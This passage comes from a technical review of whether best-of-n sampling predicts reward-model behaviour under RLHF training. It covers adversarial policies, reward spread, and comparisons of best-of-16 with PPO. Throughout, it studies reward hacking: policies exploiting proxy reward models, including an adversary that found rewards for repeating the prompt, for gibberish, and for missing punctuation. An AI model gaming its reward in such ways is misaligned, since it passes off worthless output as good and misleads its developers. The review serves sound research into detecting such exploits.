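A developer can also fine-tune the policy on its best-of-n picks and repeat the process. If fine-tuning copied the distribution of the picks exactly, $k$ rounds of best-of-n would equal one round with $n^k$ samples. The chance that a pick scores below quantile $u$ of the original policy's rewards is $u^n$ after one round and $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$ after two. Three rounds of best-of-100 would therefore use 300 samples per prompt to match best-of-1,000,000.

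Fine-tuning the policy on the selected responses may make the test more like reinforcement learning, because the policy can generalize from them instead of copying them exactly. In the six-habit example, the first round of best-of-100 selects responses with almost three habits on average. If the policy learns how common each habit is but not which ones occur together, about one in 75 of its new responses will have all six. A second round of best-of-100 will then find such a response on nearly three-quarters of prompts. But each reward model needs its own rounds of sampling and fine-tuning, so this is already a basic form of the training that the test was supposed to predict.

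#### Trained adversaries

Bukharin and colleagues argue that the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness had been to see how long training takes to exploit it. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning to search for overrated responses. The adversarial policy gets the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

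Here $R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is a second reward model. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the initial policy's responses, and $C$ is a constant that makes the lower line always worse than the upper one. Training therefore pushes the policy toward responses that $R_1$ scores above average and $R_2$ scores very low. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, a low score from $R_2$ matters much more than an even higher score from $R_1$.

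They attacked three large reward models that performed well on a standard benchmark. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary policy for three times as many steps as gave the best results. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacking response in a pair and the judge preferred the other one. These are the success rates with human judges, who rated 50 pairs for each method:

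| Reward model under attack | Ordinary overtraining | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

The weaknesses were surprisingly crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model to a long text with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to responses without punctuation. Judgments by language models were less consistent. Llama 405B's judgments confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model, though Bukharin and colleagues suspect that such judges can overrate the same responses.

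The low rates for ordinary overtraining suggest that testing with an adversary overstates how badly a reward model will do in ordinary training. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the overtrained policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. But the weaknesses the adversary found did seem to affect training. When Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial examples to the reward model's training data, policies kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps.

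Using the method to forecast how a reward model will hold up under reinforcement learning saves no compute, because training one adversary took 192 GPU-hours, the same as training an ordinary policy. The whole procedure, with two rounds of attacks, took three times as much compute as standard RLHF. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, so each reward model needs its own adversary. The search also misses any response that both reward models overrate.

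### Harm that a training run never reaches

A test with a very large $n$ can also produce a *false alarm*, in which the gold reward drops in best-of-n sampling but would hold up in the planned training run. Suppose that one response in 400 is worthless but gets a proxy reward of 1, while the rest have a proxy and gold reward of 0.7. Best-of-2,000 picks a worthless response on 99.3% of prompts, so its gold reward is close to zero. The ideal policy with $\beta=0.1$ produces one 5% of the time, so its gold reward is 0.67.

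The difference arises because best-of-n always takes the highest score, however small its lead, whereas training with a KL penalty trades off a lead of 0.3 points against the penalty for changing the policy. Early stopping can also protect the policy. If a developer stops training when the average proxy reward reaches 0.72, at most 7% of responses are worthless. But these protections depend on the settings. With $\beta=0.03$, the ideal policy produces a worthless response 98% of the time.

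*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how much harm a large $n$ can do. It measures harm by *regret*, the gold reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the method being judged, and it measures the reward model's error by $\varepsilon$, the root mean squared error on the initial policy's responses. The limit on reweighting implies that proxy and gold reward differ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ on average among best-of-n picks. In the example, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, this bound is 0.2 at $n=16$ and 1, the whole reward scale, at $n=400$.

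Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-n can do as well as any method if the developer chooses $n$ well and the initial policy gives good responses enough probability. Past a threshold, more samples make the result worse. In their tests on grade-school math problems, accuracy with one reward model rose and then fell as $n$ increased, for several initial policies. If the comparison policy always gives a response that the initial policy writes 1% of the time, a reward model error of 0.05 can leave even the best method with a regret of at least 0.125.

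Aminian and colleagues give a different bound, which depends on the reward model's largest error instead of its average error and does not grow with $n$. As $n$ increases, best-of-n converges on the response the reward model scores highest, and once it always returns that response, more samples cannot make the result worse. The bound also includes the square root of one over that response's initial probability, which is 1,000 for a one-in-a-million exploit, so the bound is usually too loose to be informative for rare exploits. Neither result predicts what PPO or GRPO will do, since both results are about selection from a fixed initial policy.

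Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as $n$ grows, any bounded gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. That would allow four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. A decline that follows a rise would therefore not reverse at larger $n$. The paper calls the point where gold reward starts to fall the *hacking threshold*.

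The statement is too broad, because the curve can change direction more than once. Suppose responses are good if their proxy reward falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a good response about 40% of the time at $n=1$, 60% at $n=4$, 10% at $n=100$ and almost 100% at $n=10{,}000$, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. The result holds if the average gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward rises. Without that assumption, a developer who sees the gold reward decline can't rule out a recovery at larger $n$.

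*Soft best-of-n* can reduce false alarms. It draws $n$ responses and chooses one at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. In the example with worthless responses, soft best-of-2,000 with $\beta=0.1$ picks a worthless one about 5% of the time, as the ideal policy does. Aminian and colleagues tested the method with a 1-billion-parameter generator and a language model as judge. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large $n$, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline.

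Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws the number of samples at random for each prompt. If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it reaches a given average reward with a KL divergence within 0.007 nats of the ideal policy's. Real scores aren't spread evenly, and converting them to quantiles to make them so would remove the two-point lead that made the one-in-a-million exploit attractive in training. Soft best-of-n keeps the lead, but it can't select a response that wasn't sampled.

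## The case that training depends on reward values and not only on their order

Best-of-n ignores the distances between scores. Two reward models that rank every response identically will therefore produce the same gold reward at every $n$ and with any size of pool, even if they would train quite different policies.

Suppose we replace every score $r$ with $g(r)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function. The responses keep their order, so the highest-scoring response in any set stays the same. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* using the quantile $F$, which $g$ doesn't change. But $g$ can change the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because that policy depends on the scores themselves and not only on their order.

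### Identical picks, different training

Take four responses to one prompt, with the gold rewards 1, 2, 4 and 3 from the earlier pool. One reward model spaces its scores evenly, and the other is top-heavy:

| Gold reward | Even score | GRPO advantage | Top-heavy score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.580 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.01 | −0.577 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.45 | 0.02 | −0.575 |
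| 3 | 3 | +1.34 | 10 | +1.732 |

With either reward model, best-of-n gives the same gold rewards as in the earlier example, peaking at $n=3$. But GRPO reinforces the best response under the even scores and suppresses it under the top-heavy ones. Under the top-heavy scores, it also treats the three lower responses almost identically, although their gold rewards range from 1 to 4.

Suppose the four responses are equally likely and training can adjust each one's probability separately. A small training step then raises the average gold reward in proportion to the sum, over the four responses, of advantage times gold reward. This sum is 3.58 for the even scores and 1.16 for the top-heavy ones, so gold reward initially rises about three times as fast with the even scores.

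*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same contrast to an unwanted behavior. Best-of-n makes the behavior more common if it is overrepresented at high quantiles, whereas light training with a KL penalty changes its rate roughly in proportion to its covariance with the reward itself. Suppose the lowest- and highest-scoring of the four responses flatter the user. Best-of-2 keeps the rate of flattery at 50% with both reward models. Under the ideal policy with $\beta=10$, the rate stays at about 50% with the even scores but rises to 65% with the top-heavy ones.

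### Multiplying every score by 0.01

A simpler change is to multiply all the scores by 0.01. The best-of-n picks stay the same, but the PPO objective becomes

$$0.01\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}} = 0.01\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r] - 100\,\beta D_{\text{KL}}\big)$$

With a fixed $\beta$, dividing every reward by 100 has the same effect as making the KL penalty 100 times as strong. For the even scores and $\beta=0.5$, the ideal policy gives the top response a probability of 86%. After the rescaling, that falls to 26%, barely above the initial 25%. A developer who compares reward models under one fixed penalty may therefore be comparing very different amounts of optimization.

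Multiplying every reward by 0.01 doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and the factor cancels. In the standard form, also used in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, so its strength relative to the advantages doesn't change either. Rescaling would matter only if an implementation subtracted the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing.

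GRPO divides each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, so scores of 2.000, 2.001, 2.002 and 2.003 produce the same advantages as 0, 1, 2 and 3. If those tiny differences are noise, GRPO reinforces the noise as strongly as it would a real difference in quality.

PPO users can standardize each reward model's scores before training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proves that this removes the difference between two reward models if one's scores are the other's multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Standardizing can't make the even and top-heavy scores equivalent, because no such multiplication and shift turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 10.

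Amini and colleagues go further and train on the order alone. Their simplified objective replaces the proxy reward with the logarithm of its quantile:

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log F(y)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})$$

Amini and colleagues used PPO to train a small GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews with the full version of this objective, and compared this method with three other fine-tuning methods. They looked for the best trade-offs between staying close to the initial policy and achieving a high average reward or win rate. Their method supplied half of these trade-offs in both comparisons, while ordinary PPO supplied 4% and 33%. A best-of-n test measures the relevant property of the reward model for developers who train this way, but most developers train on raw or standardized scores.

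### Reward spread and the speed of training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the *reward spread*, the variance of a reward model's scores over a policy's responses to one prompt. The spread depends on the distances between scores, since it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses. It is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly.

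Their main theorem gives a minimum for the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$:

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{init}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

The denominator contains the spread averaged over the training prompts. The minimum applies to both the proxy reward and the gold reward. A spread 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. Multiplying all scores by 0.01 shrinks the spread by a factor of 10,000 and makes the minimum about 22 times longer.

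The proof begins with the gradient, the direction and size of the change that training makes to the policy's weights. Each response contributes in proportion to its advantage, so the gradient nearly vanishes when all the scores are close together. Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives also vanish when the spread is low, so the gradient does not grow quickly and the policy stays near its starting point for some time.

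The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also gives only a minimum training time, so a high spread doesn't guarantee fast progress. The constant $C$ is too small for the formula to predict the length of a real run, because it includes dividing by eight times the square of the maximum response length. For a maximum of 512 tokens, that divisor is about two million.

#### When a worse ranking trains a better policy

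Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that gets almost every comparison wrong can make it fast. For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of 100 responses. A reward model scores the best one 1 and the other 99 below 0.01, in reverse order of quality, so it orders only 2% of the pairs correctly. Training still works because only the best response scores above average, so its probability grows quickly. Best-of-16 sampling, however, fails to draw that response 85% of the time and then returns the worst of the 16 it drew.

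Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever the policy and the value of $n$. In this example, therefore, the accurate reward model with a tiny spread would do better under best-of-16, while the inaccurate one would do better in a short training run. They leave other effects of reward model properties on best-of-n to future work.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found another way a wrong ranking can help. In their simplified model, how fast a response's probability grows depends on its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so a common, mediocre response can outgrow a rare, excellent one. In simulations, they gave the best response a gold reward of 1, a mediocre response 0.8 and all the others −1. When they trained directly on the gold reward, the policy first concentrated on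 the mediocre response and stalled there. When they lowered the mediocre response's proxy reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best response.

The altered reward would do badly on a best-of-n test. If the best response has an initial probability of 1% and the mediocre one 30%, best-of-16 reaches an average gold reward of 0.82 with the correct scores and −0.24 with the altered ones. A best-of-n test can therefore make an error look harmful even though it speeds up training.

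### Six reward models and one policy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a policy built on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. Their gold reward was ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, and they used it to relabel the training data of UltraFeedback, a public set of preference comparisons. They trained reward models on about 33,000 prompts and the policy on 8,000.

They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons. The first used only comparisons between responses from the initial policy. The share of these comparisons fell in equal steps to zero for the fifth model, and comparisons between UltraFeedback's own responses made up the rest. As the share fell, the spread on the initial policy's responses dropped from 0.63 to 0.31 and accuracy on them dropped from 66% to 59%, while accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses rose from 63% to 76%.

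Razin and colleagues made the sixth reward model by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept the accuracy at 100% but reduced the spread from 0.26 to 0.11. They also trained a policy on the unaltered gold reward.

To compare spreads, they standardized each reward model's scores across all prompts together, giving a total variance of 1. A spread of 0.63 therefore means that about 63% of the variance comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, and the rest from differences between prompts. Neither best-of-n nor training can use differences between prompts to choose among responses to the same prompt.

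They trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that subtracts from each response's score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The gold reward rose significantly more slowly under the artificial reward model than under less accurate ones. For the first two epochs or so, it rose faster under one of the trained reward models than when the policy was trained on the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the trained reward models and sometimes fell.

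Best-of-n picks the same responses with the artificial reward model as with the gold reward at every $n$, because the scaling preserved the order of the responses to every prompt. This is the clearest case in the paper of a reward model that best-of-n would rank first but that loses in a short training run. The result doesn't carry over to GRPO, because dividing by each group's standard deviation would undo the scaling and give the same advantages as the gold reward. Razin and colleagues did run GRPO, but with public reward models.

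#### How well spread predicts the gain

They measured how closely the spread correlated with the gain in reward after one epoch. They then repeated the experiment with several versions of a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. The table gives Pearson correlations across the six reward models. The last column uses the average of spread and accuracy instead of spread alone.

| Experiment | Spread and proxy gain | Spread and gold gain | Spread with accuracy, and gold gain |
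|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback first | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of rewards | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Spread predicted the proxy gain well in most of the experiments, but outside the main experiment it predicted the gold gain much less well. This makes sense because spread affects how fast the policy moves, while accuracy affects whether it moves in a good direction. Adding accuracy to spread helped in every case, though very little when the researchers had fine-tuned the initial policy on UltraFeedback. In that experiment the five trained reward models had similar spreads, between 0.69 and 0.76.

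Accuracy alone predicted the gold gain poorly in the main experiment, with correlations of −0.28 on the initial policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. The artificial reward model contributed to this because it was designed to combine perfect accuracy with slow training, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship can differ for other reward models. The sample of six reward models is also small. The rank correlation between spread and gold gain was 0.71, and two unrelated rankings of six items would agree at least that well about 7% of the time.

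In the experiment with different scaling, each reward model's scores were divided by the square root of its average spread, so every reward model had the same average spread during training. The original spread still predicted the proxy gain. The theorem can't explain this by itself, because its minimum depends on the average spread, which was now equal across the models. The original spread may also reflect some other property of these reward models.

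### The best reward model depends on the policy

The same reward model can have a high spread on one policy's responses and a low spread on another's. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one excellent response and the same low score to everything else. For a policy that writes the excellent response 20% of the time, the spread is large and training is fast. For a policy that writes it once in a million attempts, almost every response gets the same score, so training is slow. Razin and colleagues prove that the faster of two reward models for training one policy can be the slower for training another, even when both policies start with the same average gold reward.

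They also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models. The reward model that produced the highest gold reward varied from policy to policy and wasn't always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest spread for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in gold reward.

A best-of-n test with a different generator can therefore mislead even if the generator makes the same kinds of mistakes as the policy that the developer will train, because its responses may give a different spread. (Shared lineage between reward model and policy is a separate issue.)

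### Robust, or barely optimized?

Low spread can make a bad reward model look safe. If the policy hardly moves, it has little chance to exploit the reward model's errors, so the proxy–gold gap stays small and the gold reward doesn't decline. These invented results compare two reward models. All gains are in standard deviations of the initial policy's scores for the same prompt:

| Training steps | Proxy gain, low spread | Gold gain, low spread | Proxy gain, high spread | Gold gain, high spread |
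|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

After 2,000 steps, the low-spread reward model has a gap of 0.12 and no decline, while the other has a gap of 1.50 and has lost 0.20 from its peak. A developer who compared them at equal training time would call the low-spread reward model more robust.

Plotting the gold gain against the proxy gain reverses that judgment. At a proxy gain of 0.40, the low-spread reward model has produced a gold gain of 0.28 and the high-spread one 0.38, so the low-spread model gives less real improvement for the same gain in score. Its curve stops there because its policy never reached a higher proxy gain, which leaves no evidence about the model beyond that point.

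If the scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-2 raises the proxy reward by 0.56 standard deviations. The low-spread policy in the table gained less than that in 2,000 steps. Matching the proxy gain to a value of $n$, as before, shows that the policy has undergone less optimization than best-of-2, which is too little to show that a reward model is robust.

When a reward model's scores are close together, best-of-n may give a more useful warning than a short training run, because it picks the highest-scoring response however small the differences are. Best-of-256 might reveal a problem that would appear in training only after many more steps, or with a larger learning rate or a weaker KL penalty. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on how long the developer plans to train.

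### Measuring spread on the same pool

A developer can calculate the spread from the best-of-n pool without any training or gold labels. For each prompt, they take the variance of the proxy rewards, then average it over the prompts. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with ten responses each, which is 1% of the 500,000 responses in the earlier example. The objection that best-of-n ignores the distances between rewards therefore applies only if the developer looks at nothing but the picked responses.

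*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows how measuring reward variance can inform reward design. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, with its weights frozen, wrote 16 responses per prompt, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored them on a list of criteria. The weighted average of all the criteria had a variance of 0.10, lower than any of the five groups of criteria had separately (the accuracy group, for instance, had 0.17). Averaging can cancel differences between responses that are good in different ways, which weakens the training signal.

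There is also theoretical support for expecting faster progress from a high spread. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy-gradient method and a small enough learning rate $\eta$, the expected gain in proxy reward from one step is at least

$$\frac{\eta\, c}{4}\,\text{Var}_y[r(x,y)]$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This complements the theorem of Razin and colleagues, which limits progress when the spread is low. But the proof assumes that the squared size of the gradient is at least $c$ times the spread, which is most of what one would want to establish. It also says nothing about gold reward.

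A measurement on the initial policy can also go out of date. When responses earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, the spread is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct responses. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) uses this to argue that the policy learns most from prompts with $p=0.5$. The spread on such a prompt is 0.25, but it falls to about 0.05 once 95% of the policy's responses are correct. A prompt with $p=0.01$ starts with a spread of about 0.01 but may become much more informative as the policy improves.

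In the closest recent test of such measurements, Shang and colleagues trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They tried to predict the gain in gold reward from measurements on the initial policy. They modified ranking accuracy to ignore a wrong ranking if every worse response scored below the policy's average proxy reward, because training rarely reinforces responses below that average. The modified accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy and led to a better choice of reward model, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

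Their comparison covered only versions of accuracy, so it doesn't show how well spread would have done on the same 13 reward models. No published study appears to have tested whether spread and a best-of-n curve from the same pool together predict training better than the curve alone.

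## What happened when the same reward models went through both

Theory gives reasons both for and against expecting best-of-n to predict how reward models perform in reinforcement learning. Researchers could settle the question by running many reward models through both methods and checking whether the models rank in the same order. Few published studies do this, and the largest set of results comes from Malik and colleagues, who used best-of-n and PPO to validate their RewardBench 2 benchmark.

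### Seventeen reward models under best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models and PPO with 17. Both methods started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, so the choice of generator can't explain any disagreement between them. The best-of-16 score averages seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The PPO score averages nine tasks at the best checkpoint of each run, and the initial policy scores 54.1 on the same nine. Because the task lists differ, readers can compare only the order of the reward models between the columns.

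The researchers trained these 17 reward models themselves. Twelve started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, two from a later version of the same model (Tulu 3 8B RL) and three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The training data were the 270,000 comparisons that the Tulu developers had used, a set of 80,000 called Skywork, or both. For three reward models, the researchers flipped preference labels on purpose to produce bad ones. Here are all 17, in order of their best-of-16 score and with the paper's numbering:

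| No. | Starting model | Training data | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Llama Instruct | Both | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama Instruct | Both | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama Instruct | Tulu | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 2 | Tulu SFT | Both | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 4 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 7 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 1 | Tulu RL | Both | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 5 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 52.2 | 60.1 |
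| 3 | Tulu RL | Both | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 8 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 6 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 16 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 10 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 17 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| 9 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 11 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The three best reward models under best-of-16 are among the worst under PPO. Number 13, which ranked first under best-of-16, improved the policy by only 0.4 points over its starting score. Number 9 came third from last under best-of-16 but improved the policy by 6.1 points. A developer who trained only on number 13 would have ended up with a worse policy than one who trained on number 10, a reward model that learned from flipped labels.

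Best-of-16 did identify the worst reward models. Models 11 and 12 came last under both methods, and training against model 12 left the policy 16 points worse than it was at the start.

### How far the two rankings agree

Malik and colleagues don't report a correlation between best-of-16 and PPO, so the correlations in this part are calculated from their published scores. The Pearson correlation across all 17 reward models is 0.85. Almost all of that comes from number 12, whose scores are so low under both methods that a straight line fitted to all the points must pass near it. Without number 12, the correlation is 0.18.

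The Spearman correlation compares ranks, so one extreme score has much less effect on it. The next table shows this correlation for several groups of reward models. The last column replaces best-of-16 with the score on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model gives its highest score to the one correct response out of four.

| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-16 and PPO | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
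|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| All except those with flipped labels | 14 | −0.36 | −0.72 |
| All except those built on Llama Instruct | 14 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Tulu starting model and Tulu data (1–12) | 12 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| The same, without flipped labels (1–9) | 9 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

Across all 17 reward models, the best-of-16 ranking is almost no use for predicting the PPO ranking. Leaving out the three built on Llama Instruct raises the correlation to 0.63, the most encouraging figure in the table, but that means dropping the models it predicted worst after seeing the results. The group of twelve is a fairer basis because Malik and colleagues defined it themselves, by whether the reward model's starting model and training prompts matched the PPO run. Its correlation is 0.54, and two unrelated rankings of twelve items would agree this closely less than 5% of the time.

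Even that figure depends on the three bad reward models. Among the nine good ones, the correlation is zero. But their PPO scores all lie between 59.5 and 60.7, a range hardly wider than the 0.8-point gap between reward models 4 and 7. Those two have the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of training epochs, and presumably differ only in their random seed. No test could reliably rank reward models whose true differences are smaller than that gap.

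Choosing the wrong reward model among these nine would also lower the PPO score only slightly. The best reranker in the group, number 2, leads to a PPO score of 60.4, which is 0.3 points below the group's best and slightly above its average of 60.1. But among all 17 reward models, the best reranker leads to a score of 54.5, while a random choice would average 57.1 and the best choice would reach 60.7.

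In every row, best-of-16 has a higher correlation with PPO than the benchmark score does. With so few reward models, the advantage could be luck. Best-of-16 also had the benefit of testing the reward models on responses from the policy itself, while RewardBench 2 uses responses from many other models. The two measurements still rank reward models similarly, with a Pearson correlation of 0.87 across all 113. Malik and colleagues found that other accuracy benchmarks also predict best-of-n well and PPO poorly.

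### A different lineage

A model's *lineage* is the family of checkpoints from which its developers trained it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT are closely related, since both are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. But Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked much less well when the reward model was trained from the Instruct model and the policy from the Tulu model.

The table contains some nearly controlled comparisons. Reward models 2, 13 and 14 were trained on the same two datasets for one epoch at the same learning rate, but model 2 started from Tulu SFT and the other two from Llama Instruct. Starting from Llama raised the best-of-16 score from 53.8 to 55.7 or 56.4, but lowered the PPO score from 60.4 to 55.8 or 54.5. Model 15 allows the same comparison with models 4 and 7, using Tulu data alone. The Llama version scores 1.1 to 1.7 points higher under best-of-16 and 3.1 to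 3.9 points lower under PPO. In both comparisons, best-of-16 would have predicted an improvement under PPO when the score actually fell.

To check whether the KL penalty was causing the gap, Malik and colleagues also trained policies on the Llama-based reward models with a weaker penalty, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, but the gap remained.

The researchers don't establish why lineage matters. One clue comes from a separate experiment in which reward models scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models tended to rank responses from models in their own lineage higher than other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it persisted when they compared only reward models with the same training data.

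This preference might do little harm in a best-of-n test, where every response in the pool comes from the Tulu policy. In training, a Llama-based reward model could push the policy to respond more like Llama Instruct, whether or not that improves the answers. Nobody has tested this explanation on these reward models. Another possible cause is reward spread, which depends on both the policy and the reward model.

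#### Different training prompts

The other mismatch Malik and colleagues identify is between the prompts used to train a reward model and the prompts used in PPO. Reward models 16 and 17 were trained only on Skywork data, while the PPO prompts came from the Tulu data. Their PPO scores are 57.0 and 58.5, below those of all nine reward models with matching prompts and correct labels.

Here a low best-of-16 score gives some warning of a lower score under PPO. Number 17 has the same starting model, learning rate and number of epochs as number 2, but lacks the Tulu data. It scores 4.6 points lower under best-of-16 and 1.9 lower under PPO. However, some reward models with low best-of-16 scores still do well in training. Number 9 has an even lower best-of-16 score than number 17 and does very well in training, so a developer who discarded every reward model scoring below 50 under best-of-16 would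 discard it along with the bad ones.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself, with the same data and settings but starting from a model in the policy's own lineage. Their results fit this advice. The best reranker, number 13, shares its recipe with number 2, which started from Tulu SFT and has the second-highest PPO score.

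#### What a low PPO score can mean

These results don't show how exploitable each reward model is. The PPO column reports task performance but not proxy reward, so it can't be used to calculate a proxy–gold gap. The policy trained on reward model 13 may have greatly increased its proxy reward while its answers got no better, which would be overoptimization, or the policy may have hardly changed. Either would give a score close to 54.1.

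Using the best checkpoint also hides any later decline, so the nine good reward models may differ more in exploitability than their scores show. Similarly, testing only best-of-16 can't show whether quality would fall at a larger $n$. The experiment is therefore more useful for choosing a reward model for a well-monitored training run than for predicting collapse in a long one.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

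A smaller experiment gives more favorable results. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model to run best-of-1,280 sampling on 2,733 prompts and to train one PPO policy without a KL penalty.

They needed a gold reward, and instead of training an eleventh reward model they gave each of the ten that role in turn, with the other nine as proxies. This produces 90 proxy–gold pairs from only ten PPO runs, because the policies stay the same and only the standard for judging them changes. For each pair, they calculated how much of the achievable improvement the proxy delivered:

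$$\frac{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{init}})}{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $J_{\text{gold}}$ is a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy optimized against the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ is the policy optimized against the gold reward model. If optimizing against the gold reward model raises the gold reward by 2 points and optimizing against the proxy raises it by 1.5, the result is 0.75. A negative result means optimizing against the proxy lowered the gold reward.

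Wen and colleagues measured how well a proxy's accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as the gold model, predicts this outcome. The Spearman correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. They had expected a lower figure for PPO because best-of-n stays closer to the initial policy and is more stable.

The exact size of that difference is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives 0.48 for PPO without a KL penalty, apparently with the same reward models, so its two PPO figures differ about as much as PPO and best-of-n do. The 90 pairs are also far from independent, since each policy appears in many of them.

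A moderate KL penalty made PPO more predictable. The correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.1. Wen and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps PPO nearer to its starting point, where best-of-n also stays. A penalty that is too strong limits how much the reward can rise, so random variation between runs matters more. With a penalty of 0.5, training sometimes collapsed.

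#### Why these two correlations don't settle the question

It is tempting to reason that if accuracy predicts both outcomes, each outcome must predict the other. That doesn't follow. If a measurement has a correlation of $a$ with one outcome and $b$ with another, the correlation between the two outcomes can be anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

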